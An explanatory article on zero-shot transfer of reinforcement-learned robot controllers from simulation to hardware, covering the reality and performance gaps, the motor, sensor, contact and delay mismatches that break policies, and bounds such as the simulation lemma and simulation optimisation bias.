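# Zero-shot transfer of learned robot controllers from simulation to hardware: why they fail, why they are frozen and how they are tested

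## What is zero-shot transfer from simulation to hardware?

Zero-shot transfer from simulation to hardware means training a robot's controller entirely inside a computer model of the robot and then running it on the physical machine with no further training (hence "zero-shot"). "Sim-to-real transfer" is a wider term that also covers methods that train on some real data. Sim-to-real methods have produced four-legged robots that cross rough ground and drones that beat human champions at racing.

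The controller is a *policy*, a function that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. For a walking robot, the inputs might be the joint angles, the tilt of the body and the speed an operator has asked for, and the output might be a target position for each joint. The function is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many numbers called weights. Training the policy means changing these weights. A low-level controller, which runs in a faster loop, often in the motor's firmware, carries out the policy's commands.

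### Learning by trial and error

Most of these policies come from reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. At every time step, the policy issues a command, the robot and its surroundings change slightly, and a scoring rule written by the engineers returns a number, the reward. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used fewer than ten reward terms to teach two models of humanoid robot to walk. The robot gained reward for matching a commanded speed and turning rate, and for every time step on which it had not fallen. It lost reward for crossing its feet, leaning away from upright and changing its commands abruptly. An attempt ended as soon as anything other than a foot touched the ground.

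The learning algorithm tries to raise the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards over a whole attempt, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and determines how strongly future rewards count. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 5% of its value at γ = 0.97 and about 37% at γ = 0.99. Seo and colleagues found the lower setting helpful for plain walking and the higher one for copying long human movements such as a dance. The algorithm adjusts the weights to favour actions that raised the return, runs more attempts, and repeats this a great many times.

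Because of that repetition, training happens in a physics simulator, a program that models the robot and its surroundings. The simulator uses the present state and the motor commands to compute where everything will be a fraction of a second later and what the sensors would then read. Shi writes in *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of slides for a Stanford course, that simulated data is cheap, fast and safe to collect, and that nothing wears out. The data also comes labelled, since the simulator has exact values for things that are hard to measure on a real robot, such as the friction under each foot.

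Simulation is fast mostly because many copies run at once. *Space Robotics Bench* (2025), a collection of simulated tasks for robots beyond Earth, reached about 15,000 steps a second on one workstation graphics card while running 512 copies of a typical walking or grasping task. If each step covers a fiftieth of a second, that is five minutes of robot experience for every second of computing. With thousands of copies, Seo and colleagues trained their walking policies in 15 minutes on a single card, with the robots shoved every few seconds in simulation.

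Figure AI's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a commercial example. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, simulated thousands of copies of its Figure 02 at once, each with slightly different physical properties, and trained one network to control them all over varied terrain and through trips, slips and shoves. The training rewarded the network for imitating human walking, which gave the gait its heel-strikes and swinging arms, and for keeping to the commanded speed and using little power. The company reports gathering years of simulated experience in a few hours. Four thousand copies running at ordinary speed accumulate a year of experience in a little over two hours. Engineers then put the network on the physical robots without further tuning, and a video shows ten of them walking with the same network weights.

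Figure gave no count of falls, so the walk is good evidence that such a transfer can work, but not of how often it does. The evidence for the successor has the same limit. Figure AI's *Introducing Helix 02*, from January 2026, describes a whole-body controller trained in more than 200,000 parallel simulated environments. It issues commands a thousand times a second and helps a robot unload a dishwasher. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* noted that the company had published neither error rates nor the number of attempts behind the footage.

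### The reality gap and the performance gap

Figure AI concedes in its account of the walking controller that a policy trained in simulation is "guaranteed to work only on these simulated robots". That remark involves two separate quantities that people often confuse.

The *reality gap* is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) defines its main parts, dynamics and perception, as average mismatches. The dynamics mismatch is between what the simulator predicts will happen next and what does happen, averaged over the states and actions that occur in the real environment. The perception mismatch is between simulated and real sensor readings, averaged the same way. The survey also includes differences in the motors and in the design of the whole system, such as communication delays. Some of the mismatch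 comes from wrong numbers, such as a slightly incorrect mass, and some from effects that the simulator leaves out.

The *performance gap* concerns results. For a given policy π it is

performance gap = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

where J is the expected return, meaning the average return over many attempts, in the simulator and on the robot respectively. Engineers often put a success rate in its place. The reality gap depends on the simulator and the robot alone; the performance gap depends on the policy too, so two policies from the same simulator can lose very different amounts on the same machine.

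A policy can therefore have a small performance gap even when the reality gap is large. Suppose the floor has a friction coefficient of 0.9 in the simulator and 0.5 in reality. A foot slips only when the ratio of sideways to downward force on it exceeds that coefficient. A policy that walks with short steps and never exceeds a ratio of 0.3 gets the same result on both floors. A policy that sprints and brakes at 0.7 stays up in the simulator but falls on the real floor, because it requires more friction than that floor can provide.

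Feedback also helps, because if a leg swings less far than the simulator predicted, the next sensor reading shows it and the next command can correct for it. For such reasons, Aljalbout and colleagues hold that an exact replica of the real world is neither achievable in practice nor necessary. They cite experiments in which a learned dynamics model fitted closely around high-return behaviour worked better for control than one fitted evenly everywhere. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) cites work by Truong and colleagues suggesting that lower-fidelity simulation can even improve navigation in real buildings.

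The performance gap is a misleading target, because a controller can perform equally badly in simulation and on hardware. Aljalbout and colleagues state the aim of sim-to-real transfer as making the gap as small as possible. Taken literally, a robot that lies on the floor in both settings meets that aim. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that a policy that acts at random will probably have a gap of zero, and they recommend looking first at performance under test conditions.

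The problem also occurs in practice. *Zero-HLM* (2026), a project on humanoids that walk and handle objects, compared two policies on one task. The first, trained only on real-robot data, succeeded in 31% of simulated attempts and 40% of real ones. The second, trained on simulated data, succeeded in 39% and 35%. The gaps are 9 and 4 percentage points, so the policy with the smaller gap did worse on the robot. Because the formula takes the absolute value, the gap also doesn't show that the first policy did better in reality than in simulation.

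### The zero-shot policy transfer problem

The term has two origins, both from 2017. In *ADAPT*, Harrison, Garg and colleagues (2017) posed and named the zero-shot policy transfer problem, in which a policy is trained on one system and scored by its average initial return on a target system with different dynamics, without any training on the target. They allowed unlimited use of the simulator before the first execution on the target. They noted that the problem cannot be solved without some assumption about the simulator, since the two sets of dynamics could otherwise differ arbitrarily. They assumed that the target follows the simulator's dynamics plus a bounded disturbance at each step.

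Their own method added a second controller that continually replans to keep the target system near the path the policy would have taken in simulation. It earned between 50% and 300% more reward than transferring the policy directly. Both target systems, a car and a two-jointed arm, were themselves simulated, so these tests did not include hardware.

*DARLA* (Higgins, Pal and colleagues, 2017) studies transfer when the images change but the physics stays roughly the same. In its example, an agent learns to collect oranges in blue rooms and avoid apples in red ones, and then encounters oranges in red rooms. A policy that associates each fruit with a wall colour fails there. As in the other paper, the agent gets no retraining in the new setting before evaluation.

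Kirk and colleagues gathered both versions into one definition. They start from a collection of environments that share the same possible actions. A *context* picks out one member of the collection: it can fix the physics, the sensors, the starting positions and the reward, and it stays constant for the length of an attempt. The problem then needs two sets of contexts, one for training and one for testing. An algorithm may gather a fixed amount of experience in the training contexts, and from that it must produce a policy. The score is

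J(π) = the expected return of π, averaged over the test contexts

and no training takes place in those test contexts.

Transfer from simulation to reality fits this scheme. The collection contains all the simulated worlds and the real one. Each combination of simulator settings, such as mass, friction and delay, is a training context, and the physical robot in its surroundings supplies the test contexts. Domain randomisation varies the simulator's properties during training to widen the training set, in the hope that reality will lie in or near it.

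Transfer to hardware is harder than most other cases the definition covers, for two reasons. First, no simulator generated the real robot, so good results in simulation don't give the statistical assurance that they do in many video-game benchmarks. There, a single generator produces both the training and test levels, so good results on a large sample of levels are a fair guide to the rest. Second, the reward can change. Kirk and colleagues expect it to stay the same across simulation and reality, but *Physical AI* (2026) describes an "objective gap", where success in the simulator is not success in the world. In its example, a simulated robot pushes a part to the right depth and the simulator scores it as inserted, although the part would not hold in a real fixture.

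Common usage allows more use of data from the real robot than the strict definition does. Read strictly, Kirk and colleagues' definition rules out any data from the test contexts. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) likewise defines zero-shot transfer as involving no fine-tuning or adaptation on data from the target, but it discusses a drone as a case of direct transfer even though its developers had first carefully fitted their simulator to the drone's measured behaviour. Seo and colleagues describe the ordinary working cycle as training a policy, trying it on hardware, finding a mismatch, correcting the simulator and training again from the start. In both cases, information from the real robot reaches the policy through the engineers' changes to the simulator. In common usage, the transfer is still zero-shot as long as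 the policy itself never trains on the robot, however many earlier policies failed on it.

### What a frozen policy can still do

A *frozen* policy is one whose weights no longer change, though its behaviour still can. Kirk and colleagues' definition allows a policy to take as input every observation and action so far in the attempt, and a network with memory can do this in practice. Fixed weights mean only that the same history always leads to the same command, or to the same probabilities over commands.

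If a robot walks from carpet onto ice, its feet start to slide and the last half-second of sensor readings no longer matches the commands. Given this new history, the network outputs shorter, more careful steps, although its weights haven't changed. If the memory resets when the attempt ends, the robot will respond to ice the same way next time. This adaptation counts as part of the frozen policy's performance, but improvement from one attempt to the next falls outside the zero-shot problem because the score covers a single attempt.

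A lower-level controller can also make corrections to the policy's output. The Figure 02 robots run the network's output through a torque loop, which also doesn't learn but compensates about a thousand times a second for errors in the simulated motors.

### Four meanings of "no further learning is possible"

Harrison and colleagues set aside methods that train on the target system because they consider the case "where this is not possible". Within the formal problem, this is an assumption that nobody can refute. As a claim about actual robots, it could mean several things, and different evidence would count against each.

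It could mean that the robot is physically unable to learn, perhaps because it has no spare computing power, no way of measuring its own reward, or no connection through which to receive new weights. This may be true of particular machines, but it is not true of robots in general. *World Models* (2026) describes a system, DayDreamer, that trained directly on real robots without a simulator.

A weaker claim is that learning on the robot takes too much time and labor. Reinforcement learning without a model of the environment often needs millions of examples, and a physical robot produces them one at a time, with someone standing by to pick it up. The strength of this objection depends on the method. *Position* (2026) cites a case in which better algorithms cut the real-world samples needed for a grasping task from 580,000 to 5,000.

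Even where learning on the hardware is practical, it may be too dangerous. A learner has to try actions whose results it cannot yet predict, and Harrison and colleagues warn that a robot could suffer or cause damage before the learning converges. The risk depends on the robot and its surroundings, since a mistake that is acceptable for a knee-high quadruped on a padded floor may not be for a full-sized humanoid beside a person.

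Finally, a manufacturer, site operator or regulator may approve one set of weights and forbid any change to them, perhaps because each update would mean repeating the checks. In that case the robot is able to learn, and the same people could decide to allow it.

Timing matters for all of these except the outright ban. A robot can learn while it works, or it can record data during the day and receive weights retrained on a server overnight. The second option needs little onboard computing power and no risky experiments during a shift, but the new weights will still be untried when the robot starts work in the morning. Kirk and colleagues, who built their survey on the zero-shot assumption, expect that real deployments can often relax it. *Position* goes much further and treats the gap between simulator and robot as a reason for policies to keep learning after deployment.

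## Which differences between simulator and robot break a controller?

Aljalbout and colleagues trace the reality gap to four sources. Dynamics is how the robot and the things around it move. Sensing covers the readings from cameras, gyroscopes and joint sensors. Actuation is everything between the policy's command and the force at the joint. System design includes the communication links, timing and safety software that connect the parts.

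The survey pairs each source with symptoms that an engineer might see on the robot, but it doesn't count how often each one occurs, and many of the symptoms look alike. A trembling leg could come from a slow motor, a noisy sensor, a late message or a worn gear. Whatever the source, the problem tends to grow through feedback. The real robot responds to a command differently from the simulated robot, so the next sensor readings differ too, and after a few rounds the policy may be choosing commands in situations that its training never covered.

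### Dynamics

Differences in contact cause a large share of failures, especially in robots that handle objects. When a real fingertip presses on something, the material deforms, friction changes with sliding speed, and the contact can switch between sticking, slipping and separating. To save computing time, simulators usually replace this with a few contact points, a simplified friction rule or a stiff spring. A policy trained this way learns how hard to squeeze a simulated object, but the same squeeze on the robot may let the real object slip.

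A simulator can also have the right equations but the wrong values for the robot's physical properties. Suppose a real arm has 15% more rotational inertia than the simulated one. If both brake from the same speed with the same torque (turning force), the real arm travels 15% further before it stops, so it overshoots its target.

Effects missing from the simulator are harder to correct, because no choice of parameter values will produce them. For example, most simulators model a robot's links as perfectly rigid. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) tested the effect of this omission by adding a spring to every joint of a simulated humanoid walking at 0.8 metres per second. Each spring pulled its joint back towards the starting angle, with a torque of about 26 newton metres when the joint was bent by 6 degrees. Varying the masses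 and friction during training can't reproduce a torque that grows with the angle. On hardware, *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025) found that policies for the humanoid BRUCE were brittle if the simulator left out the flex and looseness in the robot's leg linkages. Policies trained with those effects lifted a foot and stepped sooner after a disturbance, although this was judged by watching the robot, not by counting falls.

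Simulators also rarely include drops in battery voltage. An electric motor's maximum torque at low speed is proportional to the voltage across it. When many joints draw current at once, the battery's internal resistance lowers that voltage and weakens every joint. *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots* (2026) reports that the supply of a small two-legged robot with 14 joints can sag from 7.4 to 6.0 volts under full load, which cuts each joint's peak torque by 19%. The loss is largest when a robot jumps or catches itself, because it draws the most current then.

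In *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (Ongan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid jumps up to monkey bars, swings along them and jumps down. The jump took 2.11 kilowatts of mechanical power at its peak, and the battery sagged to 34.7 volts. Before the team modelled the sag, the jump drew so much current that the robot browned out: the voltage fell too low for it to keep working. They then added battery sag to the simulator and penalised the policy whenever the simulated voltage dropped below 40 volts. After that, no hardware trial ended in a brownout, and the robot completed the whole sequence in 14 of 15 trials. The team introduced the battery model and the penalty together, so the trials don't separate their effects.

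*Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight* (2026) describes drone firmware that drives the motors harder as the battery voltage falls, to keep the thrust steady. This stops working once the motors reach full power, so a drone can handle normally for much of a flight and then have too little thrust for a hard turn when the battery is low.

Other dynamic differences build up slowly as gears loosen, materials lose stiffness and motors heat up. In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) offer two sets of motors for their four-legged research robot and warn that the cheaper set, which has plastic gears, wears and overheats more easily. Aljalbout and colleagues list the symptoms as drifting performance or vibration that wasn't there when the robot was new.

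### Sensing

Simulators usually model sensor noise as independent random errors with a fixed spread. Real errors often persist from one reading to the next and depend on motion, temperature or lighting. Averaging 100 tilt readings with independent errors of about 1 degree reduces the error to about 0.1 degrees, but averaging does not reduce a constant offset of 1 degree. A policy that learned in simulation to smooth its readings would treat the offset as real tilt and make the robot lean.

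*ECO* (2026), a project on energy-efficient humanoid walking, found both kinds of error on its robot: rapid noise, mostly in the joint-speed readings, and a slow drift in the orientation estimate after a reset. The rapid noise did its damage through the low-level controller. Many robots use a proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which computes

torque = k_p × (target angle − measured angle) − k_d × measured joint speed

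The gain k_p sets how stiffly the joint holds its target, and k_d sets how strongly it resists motion. Both also multiply measurement errors. With k_d at 5 newton metre seconds per radian, an error of 0.2 radians per second in the measured speed produces a torque error of 1 newton metre. On the *ECO* robot, high ankle gains combined with sensor noise made the robot unstable when its feet touched the ground, and lowering the gains made it stable again. Because the instability appeared at ground contact, an observer could easily have blamed the simulator's contact model.

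Real sensors produce artefacts that simple simulations lack. Many cameras record an image row by row, so fast-moving objects look slanted. Lenses flare in bright light, and depth cameras leave holes around the edges of objects. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, gets weaker returns from some materials and at some angles. Ongan and colleagues' monkey bars were only 2 to 6 centimetres thick, so each scan picked up just a few intermittent returns from them. A policy trained on clean scans would have seen the bar in every scan.

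Sensor data also takes time to process. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) singles out delay in localisation, the estimate of where the car is. At 50 metres per second, an estimate that is 20 milliseconds old places the car one metre behind its true position, so the planner computes the next path from the wrong place.

### Actuation

In a typical simulator, the torque from the PD formula appears instantly at the joint. A real motor takes time to build up current and get its own rotor moving. It produces less torque the faster it turns, and its drive electronics cap the current. The gears add friction and backlash, a small free movement before the teeth engage. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, these effects make motion jerky, late or unstable, especially at high speed.

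*KlaskTron* (Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these differences on a robot that plays Klask, a tabletop game in which each player moves a striker with a magnet under the board. Stopping the striker from 0.5 metres per second takes 77 milliseconds, and reaching the same speed in the opposite direction takes another 111. The policy issues a command every 20 milliseconds, so it issues more than nine during one reversal. The striker also trails its magnet by about 4 millimetres when it changes direction. Policies trained with idealised PD controllers failed immediately on this hardware, even though the team had varied the simulator's properties during training.

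Backlash also changes where a robot's parts end up. *Learning Whole-Body Control for a Salamander Robot* (2026) found that a simulator without backlash overestimated how high the robot's front feet lifted. The slack was in the joints between the torso and the limb girdles, and adding it to the model brought the predicted height closer to the measured one. A policy trained without the slack could clear an obstacle in simulation but hit it with the real foot.

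Motor firmware is harder to inspect, because manufacturers often restrict access to it. It can contain smoothing filters, limits on how fast a command may change and its own control loops. In *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning*, Yamamori, Ishihara and colleagues (2026) had a seven-jointed arm trace a figure of eight, changing only the low-level controller between tests. On average, the hand was 37 millimetres from its simulated path with the factory controller, 4.7 millimetres with a hand-tuned PD controller and 1.3 millimetres with a controller designed to make each joint respond like the simulated joint. The motors and gears stayed the same, so most of the original error came from the control software.

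The factory controller is designed to reach the commanded angle, whereas the simulated joint behaves like a damped spring that trails behind the command. A policy trained on the soft joint may well learn to command angles beyond the target angle, and the factory controller, which follows commands more closely, will then move the arm too far or too fast.

On cheap hardware the errors can be large. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) supplied its policy with predicted joint angles for a small four-legged robot. The standard PD model mispredicted them by between 0.1 and 1.8 radians, or roughly 6 to 103 degrees. This actuation error was also a sensing error, because the policy chose its commands based on the wrong joint angles. A small neural network for each joint, fitted to 390 samples, reduced the error to at most 0.03 radians.

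In *Data-driven control of hydraulic impact hammers under strict operational and control constraints* (2026), two of the controllers for a hydraulic arm sometimes sent commands that didn't move the actuators. A dead zone, a range of small commands that produce no motion, would have this effect. A policy that sends smaller and smaller commands as it nears its target could then stop short and stay there.

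### KlaskTron-IL: half the simulated speed

Ramachandran and colleagues addressed the failures on the Klask robot by replacing the simulator's idealised motor with a neural network that predicts the next velocity from the last ten steps of commands and velocities. They trained the network on 12.5 minutes of recordings from the robot. Its typical error on validation data was 0.013 metres per second, and policies trained with it transferred zero-shot.

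A large simulation error can remain even when the transfer works. In a follow-up study, *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) tested two policies on the robot against the same human opponent, for 7.3 minutes of play in total. One was an expert trained by reinforcement learning, and the other was trained to imitate five million time steps of the expert's simulated play. With both policies, the robot's striker moved at roughly half the speed it reached in simulation under the same command. At the command limit of 0.2 metres per second, the discrepancy is around 0.1 metres per second, about eight times the validation error.

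Sohm and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the motor model, since it affects both policies alike. The two error figures may come from different versions of that model, because the version in use was trained on commands of up to 0.2 metres per second, while the platform's paper describes recordings of up to 0.7. Even so, a low error on recorded test movements was a poor predictor of speed in a game.

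Sohm and colleagues also compared behaviour as a whole. They collected values of eight geometric features of play, of the kind that positions and distances would provide, and of the commanded speed, both in simulation and on the robot. For each feature, they then computed the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of values. If each set is a pile of sand spread along a line, this is the average distance the sand has to move to turn one pile into the other. They divided each distance by the feature's range, leaving out the most extreme 1% at each end, to put all the features on one scale. A score of 0.05 therefore means an average shift of 5% of that range.

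The imitating policy scored 0.05 and the expert 0.15, so the imitator's behaviour changed less between simulator and robot. On the hardware, however, the imitator engaged the ball 31% less often than the expert and took longer to return to it after losing contact. The score also includes the speed the policy commanded but not the speed the striker reached, so a striker could score low while moving at half the commanded speed. The human opponent was present only on the hardware, which could account for some of the shift.

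Both policies kept playing despite the halved speed, probably because feedback let them keep pushing the striker while it was still short of its target. But the striker arrives late, and such a delay lets in a goal in Klask and could make a walking robot lose its balance.

### System design and the cost of delay

In many simulators, time stands still while the policy computes. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, explains that the physics advances only once the policy has returned a command, so the command seems to take effect immediately. A real robot keeps moving in the meantime. *Physical AI* writes the total delay of a simple processing chain as a sum:

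total delay = perception + state estimation + policy + communication + actuation

Delays of a few milliseconds at each stage of the control loop add up. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) trained a controller for the Unitree H1-2 humanoid with delays of 10 to 40 milliseconds on the joint commands, to match real hardware.

Control engineers use *phase margin* to describe how much delay a feedback loop can tolerate. When a standing robot sways back and forth, its controller pushes against the sway, but each push comes a little late. Engineers express this lag as an angle, with 360 degrees for one full cycle of the sway. At 180 degrees, the push comes half a cycle late, when the robot is already swinging the other way, and speeds the robot up. Whether the sway then grows depends on the size of the push. At the crossover frequency,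 the correction returning through the loop is exactly as large as the sway that caused it. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate at that frequency before the total reaches 180 degrees and the sway no longer dies out.

Delay eats into this margin. A delay of t seconds costs, at a frequency of f cycles per second (hertz),

phase lost in degrees = 360 × f × t

A control loop might have a crossover frequency of 5 hertz and a phase margin of 45 degrees in a simulator without delay. On the robot, a delay of 20 milliseconds reduces the phase margin by 360 × 5 × 0.020 = 36 degrees. The loop stays stable with the remaining 9 degrees, but the robot will wobble for several cycles after a shove. A delay of 25 milliseconds removes the whole margin, and with any longer delay each wobble is larger than the last until the motors reach their limits or the robot falls.

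The same 20 milliseconds would add only about 7 degrees of phase lag in a slow loop with a crossover at 1 hertz, but 72 degrees in a fast one at 10 hertz. A delay that goes unnoticed on a slow arm can therefore destabilize an agile robot. Filters also reduce the phase margin. Lee recommends copying any hardware filter into the simulator, because smoothing a signal also makes it lag. A simple low-pass filter with a cutoff at 20 hertz adds about 14 degrees of lag at 5 hertz. The filter and the 20-millisecond delay together add about 50 degrees, which destabilizes a loop that would have remained stable with the delay alone.

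Phase margin strictly applies to a linear loop with a single signal. A neural network that controls twenty joints is nonlinear and handles many signals, and a policy trained with delay can learn to act ahead of time. The calculation is therefore a rough guide to how a robot behaves near a steady posture.

Real delays also vary from one cycle to the next (jitter). According to the racing paper, stability often depends more on the worst-case delay than on the average. In the example above, a single late command might do little harm. But a run of commands delayed by 35 milliseconds, while the computer is busy with something else, could start an oscillation even though the average of 20 milliseconds looks safe.

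Robots can also lose communication entirely. Many slow to a safe stop after a long loss of messages, and many have virtual walls that block movement into forbidden areas. Simulators almost never include either feature. If a virtual wall holds an arm back, a policy trained without one may keep commanding the arm forward. If the robot brakes after losing messages, the policy regains control in the middle of a movement it didn't start.

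Some of these failures come from software rather than physics. Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues (2026), who describe an open-source workflow for training humanoids in *AGILE*, warn about errors when engineers move a finished policy from the simulator's software to the robot's. The two may list the joints in a different order, so that a good policy can send the knee's command to the hip. They may also scale commands or store past observations differently.

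### Which differences caused the failures in practice?

Few teams publish their failures, and fewer sort them by cause. Zhao and colleagues attribute the failures they saw during development mainly to errors in the motor models, errors in the contact physics, and policies whose motions were too aggressive for real motors to follow. Their work covered walking, crouching, standing up, dancing and picking up objects on two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1.

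Two of those three involve motors. Zhao and colleagues explain that an aggressive policy may look smooth in simulation because the simulated joints have high damping. Damping resists motion in proportion to speed, so a heavily damped joint barely moves when its commands flip rapidly back and forth. The same commands shake a real joint that has less damping. The team trained a dancing policy with and without a penalty on abrupt changes in its output. Both versions completed the dance on the robot, but the motors oscillated audibly with the version trained without the penalty.

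This ranking is an experienced team's judgement, made without a tally of failures. The team had no motion-capture system to measure the robots' movements and counted a transfer as successful if the robot carried out the task stably, so smaller errors, such as walking at the wrong speed, could have gone unrecorded. The hardware tasks also relied mainly on sensors that measure the robot's own body, so camera faults were unlikely to make the list. The ranking could be quite different for robots that steer by vision.

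### What can engineers measure and correct?

Delay is one of the easier differences to measure. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) played the same movement on a real robot hand and in simulation, then shifted the recordings in time until they lined up. This gave separate delays for the joint readings, the commands and the wrist camera, which the team added to the simulator.

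Engineers can also measure a motor's constant properties, which is part of system identification. In *Booster Lab*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how the torque of the Booster T1's motors falls with speed, then added the resulting limits and the inertia of the rotors to the simulator. The hip and knee movements of the simulated and real robots then had similar shapes, both when walking at 0.6 metres per second and when running at 2 metres per second. The study does not show the same comparison for the uncorrected simulator, so it is uncertain how much the correction contributed.

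Measuring how a motor responds at different frequencies can distinguish simulator errors that look the same to someone watching a leg tremble. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms via Simulator-Side Dynamics Normalization* (2026) drove a leg motor at a range of frequencies and recorded its response. Wrong damping mainly changed the size of the slow movements, wrong inertia changed how quickly the response faded at high frequencies, and delay caused a lag that grew with frequency. The command delay was 3 milliseconds, which is a phase lag of about 5 degrees at 5 hertz.

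Other quantities can be measured, but they vary, so no single value in the simulator would be correct. Floor friction changes from room to room, and battery voltage changes within seconds. Voltage can be read with a cheap sensor, and the policy in the drone study receives that reading, which lets it detect a loss of thrust before the drone strays far off course.

Chaotic contact sets a firmer limit, because tiny differences at the start grow until they dominate the outcome. If a part tumbles into a bin and each bounce multiplies the error in its predicted position by ten, an uncertainty of 0.1 millimetres becomes 10 centimetres after three bounces. Measuring the starting position ten times more precisely extends the prediction by only one bounce. A simulator can still get the statistics right, such as how often the part lands on its side, but it can't predict a particular fall. A policy that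 depends on such a prediction will fail in ways that look random.

Robots also change as they wear, and engineers can measure wear only after it has happened. A motor model therefore describes the motor as it was when the model was fitted. Yamamori and colleagues point out that engineers have to repeat such measurements when motors degrade or are replaced. Even then, updating the simulator doesn't change a frozen policy already on the robot, whose weights still reflect the old measurements.

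## Why does training in a simulator magnify its errors?

Many differences between simulator and robot are small, such as a few milliseconds of delay or a slightly wrong mass, but training can turn them into a large performance gap. Small errors accumulate over the thousands of steps in an attempt. Engineers keep the policy with the best simulated score, and part of that score is usually luck. The learning algorithm also tends to steer the policy into situations where the simulator's errors raise the policy's score.

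### How small errors accumulate

The *simulation lemma* limits the difference between a fixed policy's return in simulation and its return in reality. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the first version in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, to work out how accurately their algorithm had to model an unknown environment. Their version requires a finite number of states, and the more states there are, the more accurate the model must be, which makes the lemma awkward to apply to robots. A later form, given for example in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), avoids this by comparing whole distributions over the next state.

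Suppose that, after any command in any state, the simulator and the real robot never differ by more than e in the probability of any event at the next step. This largest difference is the *total variation distance*. If e is 0.001 and the simulator gives a foot a 2% chance of slipping, the real chance lies between 1.9% and 2.1%. Suppose also that both use the same rewards, which lie between 0 and R. Then for any policy π

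|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)| ≤ γeR / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor.

To derive this, let D be the largest possible difference between the simulated and real returns from the same starting state. The first reward is the same in both, so the whole difference comes from later steps, which count for γ times as much. It has two parts:

- The simulator and the robot may move to different next states. The return from any state is at most R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ), so moving a probability of e from one state to another changes the expected return by at most eR/(1 − γ).
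- Even from the same next state, the simulated and real returns can differ from then on, by at most D.

Together these give

D ≤ γeR/(1 − γ) + γD

Subtracting γD from both sides and dividing by 1 − γ gives the lemma. The square appears because an error can occur at every step, and each error can affect all the reward that follows. At γ = 0.99, each of these two effects contributes a factor of 100, so the lemma multiplies e by almost 10,000.

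With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. An error of e = 0.001 allows returns to differ by up to 9.9. An error of e = 0.01 allows a difference of up to 99, which is almost uninformative because two returns between 0 and 100 can't differ by more than 100.

Part of that looseness comes from the proof. It lets the simulator misplace another 1% of the probability at every step, which eventually adds up to more than all of it. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead tracked how much the simulated and real distributions still overlap, which is at least (1 − e)ᵗ after t steps. With the same rewards in both environments, their bound is

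|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)| ≤ R/(1 − γ) − R/(1 − γ(1 − e))

In the two examples, this gives 9.0 and 49.7 instead of 9.9 and 99. No smaller bound is possible under these assumptions, because Lobel and Parr also constructed a pair of environments whose returns differ by exactly this much. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress requires better ways of fitting simulators to data.

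Their pair of environments resembles a robot that can fall. In the first, the robot stays upright forever and earns a reward of 1 at each step. In the second, it has a probability e at every step of entering a state that it can never leave and that earns nothing. If e is 0.001 and the controller runs at 50 steps a second, the chance of staying up for a minute is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A robot that never falls in the simulator would therefore have about a 5% chance of lasting a minute in reality, and would fall after 20 seconds on average. Yet the return would drop only from 100 to 91, because at γ = 0.99 it depends mainly on rewards from the first few seconds. A team that compared returns could easily miss the problem.

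### Why the best simulated score is too high

The lemma applies to one fixed policy, but training compares many policies and keeps the one that scores best in the simulator. The simulator may underestimate the return of the policy that is actually best and overestimate the return of the one training selects. Lobel and Parr show that the selected policy's real return can therefore fall short of the best achievable by up to twice the bound, or 18 points out of 100 in the example with e = 0.001.

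Choosing the policy with the highest simulated score also favours overrated policies, even if the simulator is right on average. Suppose 100 policies would each succeed in 70% of attempts on the robot, and simulator errors shift their simulated success rates at random, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The average simulated rate is still 70%, but the highest of 100 normally distributed scores lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The chosen policy therefore appears to succeed in 80% of attempts, 10 percentage points more than it would on the robot.

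The overestimate grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 to 3.2 with 1,000. It is smaller if the policies' true success rates differ. If those rates vary as much as the errors do, the winner's score is only about 1.8 standard deviations too high, and its true success rate is above average by the same amount. Choosing by simulated score is still worthwhile in that case, but the score is a poor forecast of the true success rate.

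Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect the *simulation optimisation bias*. They consider training on n simulators drawn at random, each with slightly different physical properties. If Ĵₙ(π) is a policy's average return on those n simulators and J(π) is its average over all possible ones, then

bias = E[max Ĵₙ(π)] − max J(π) ≥ 0

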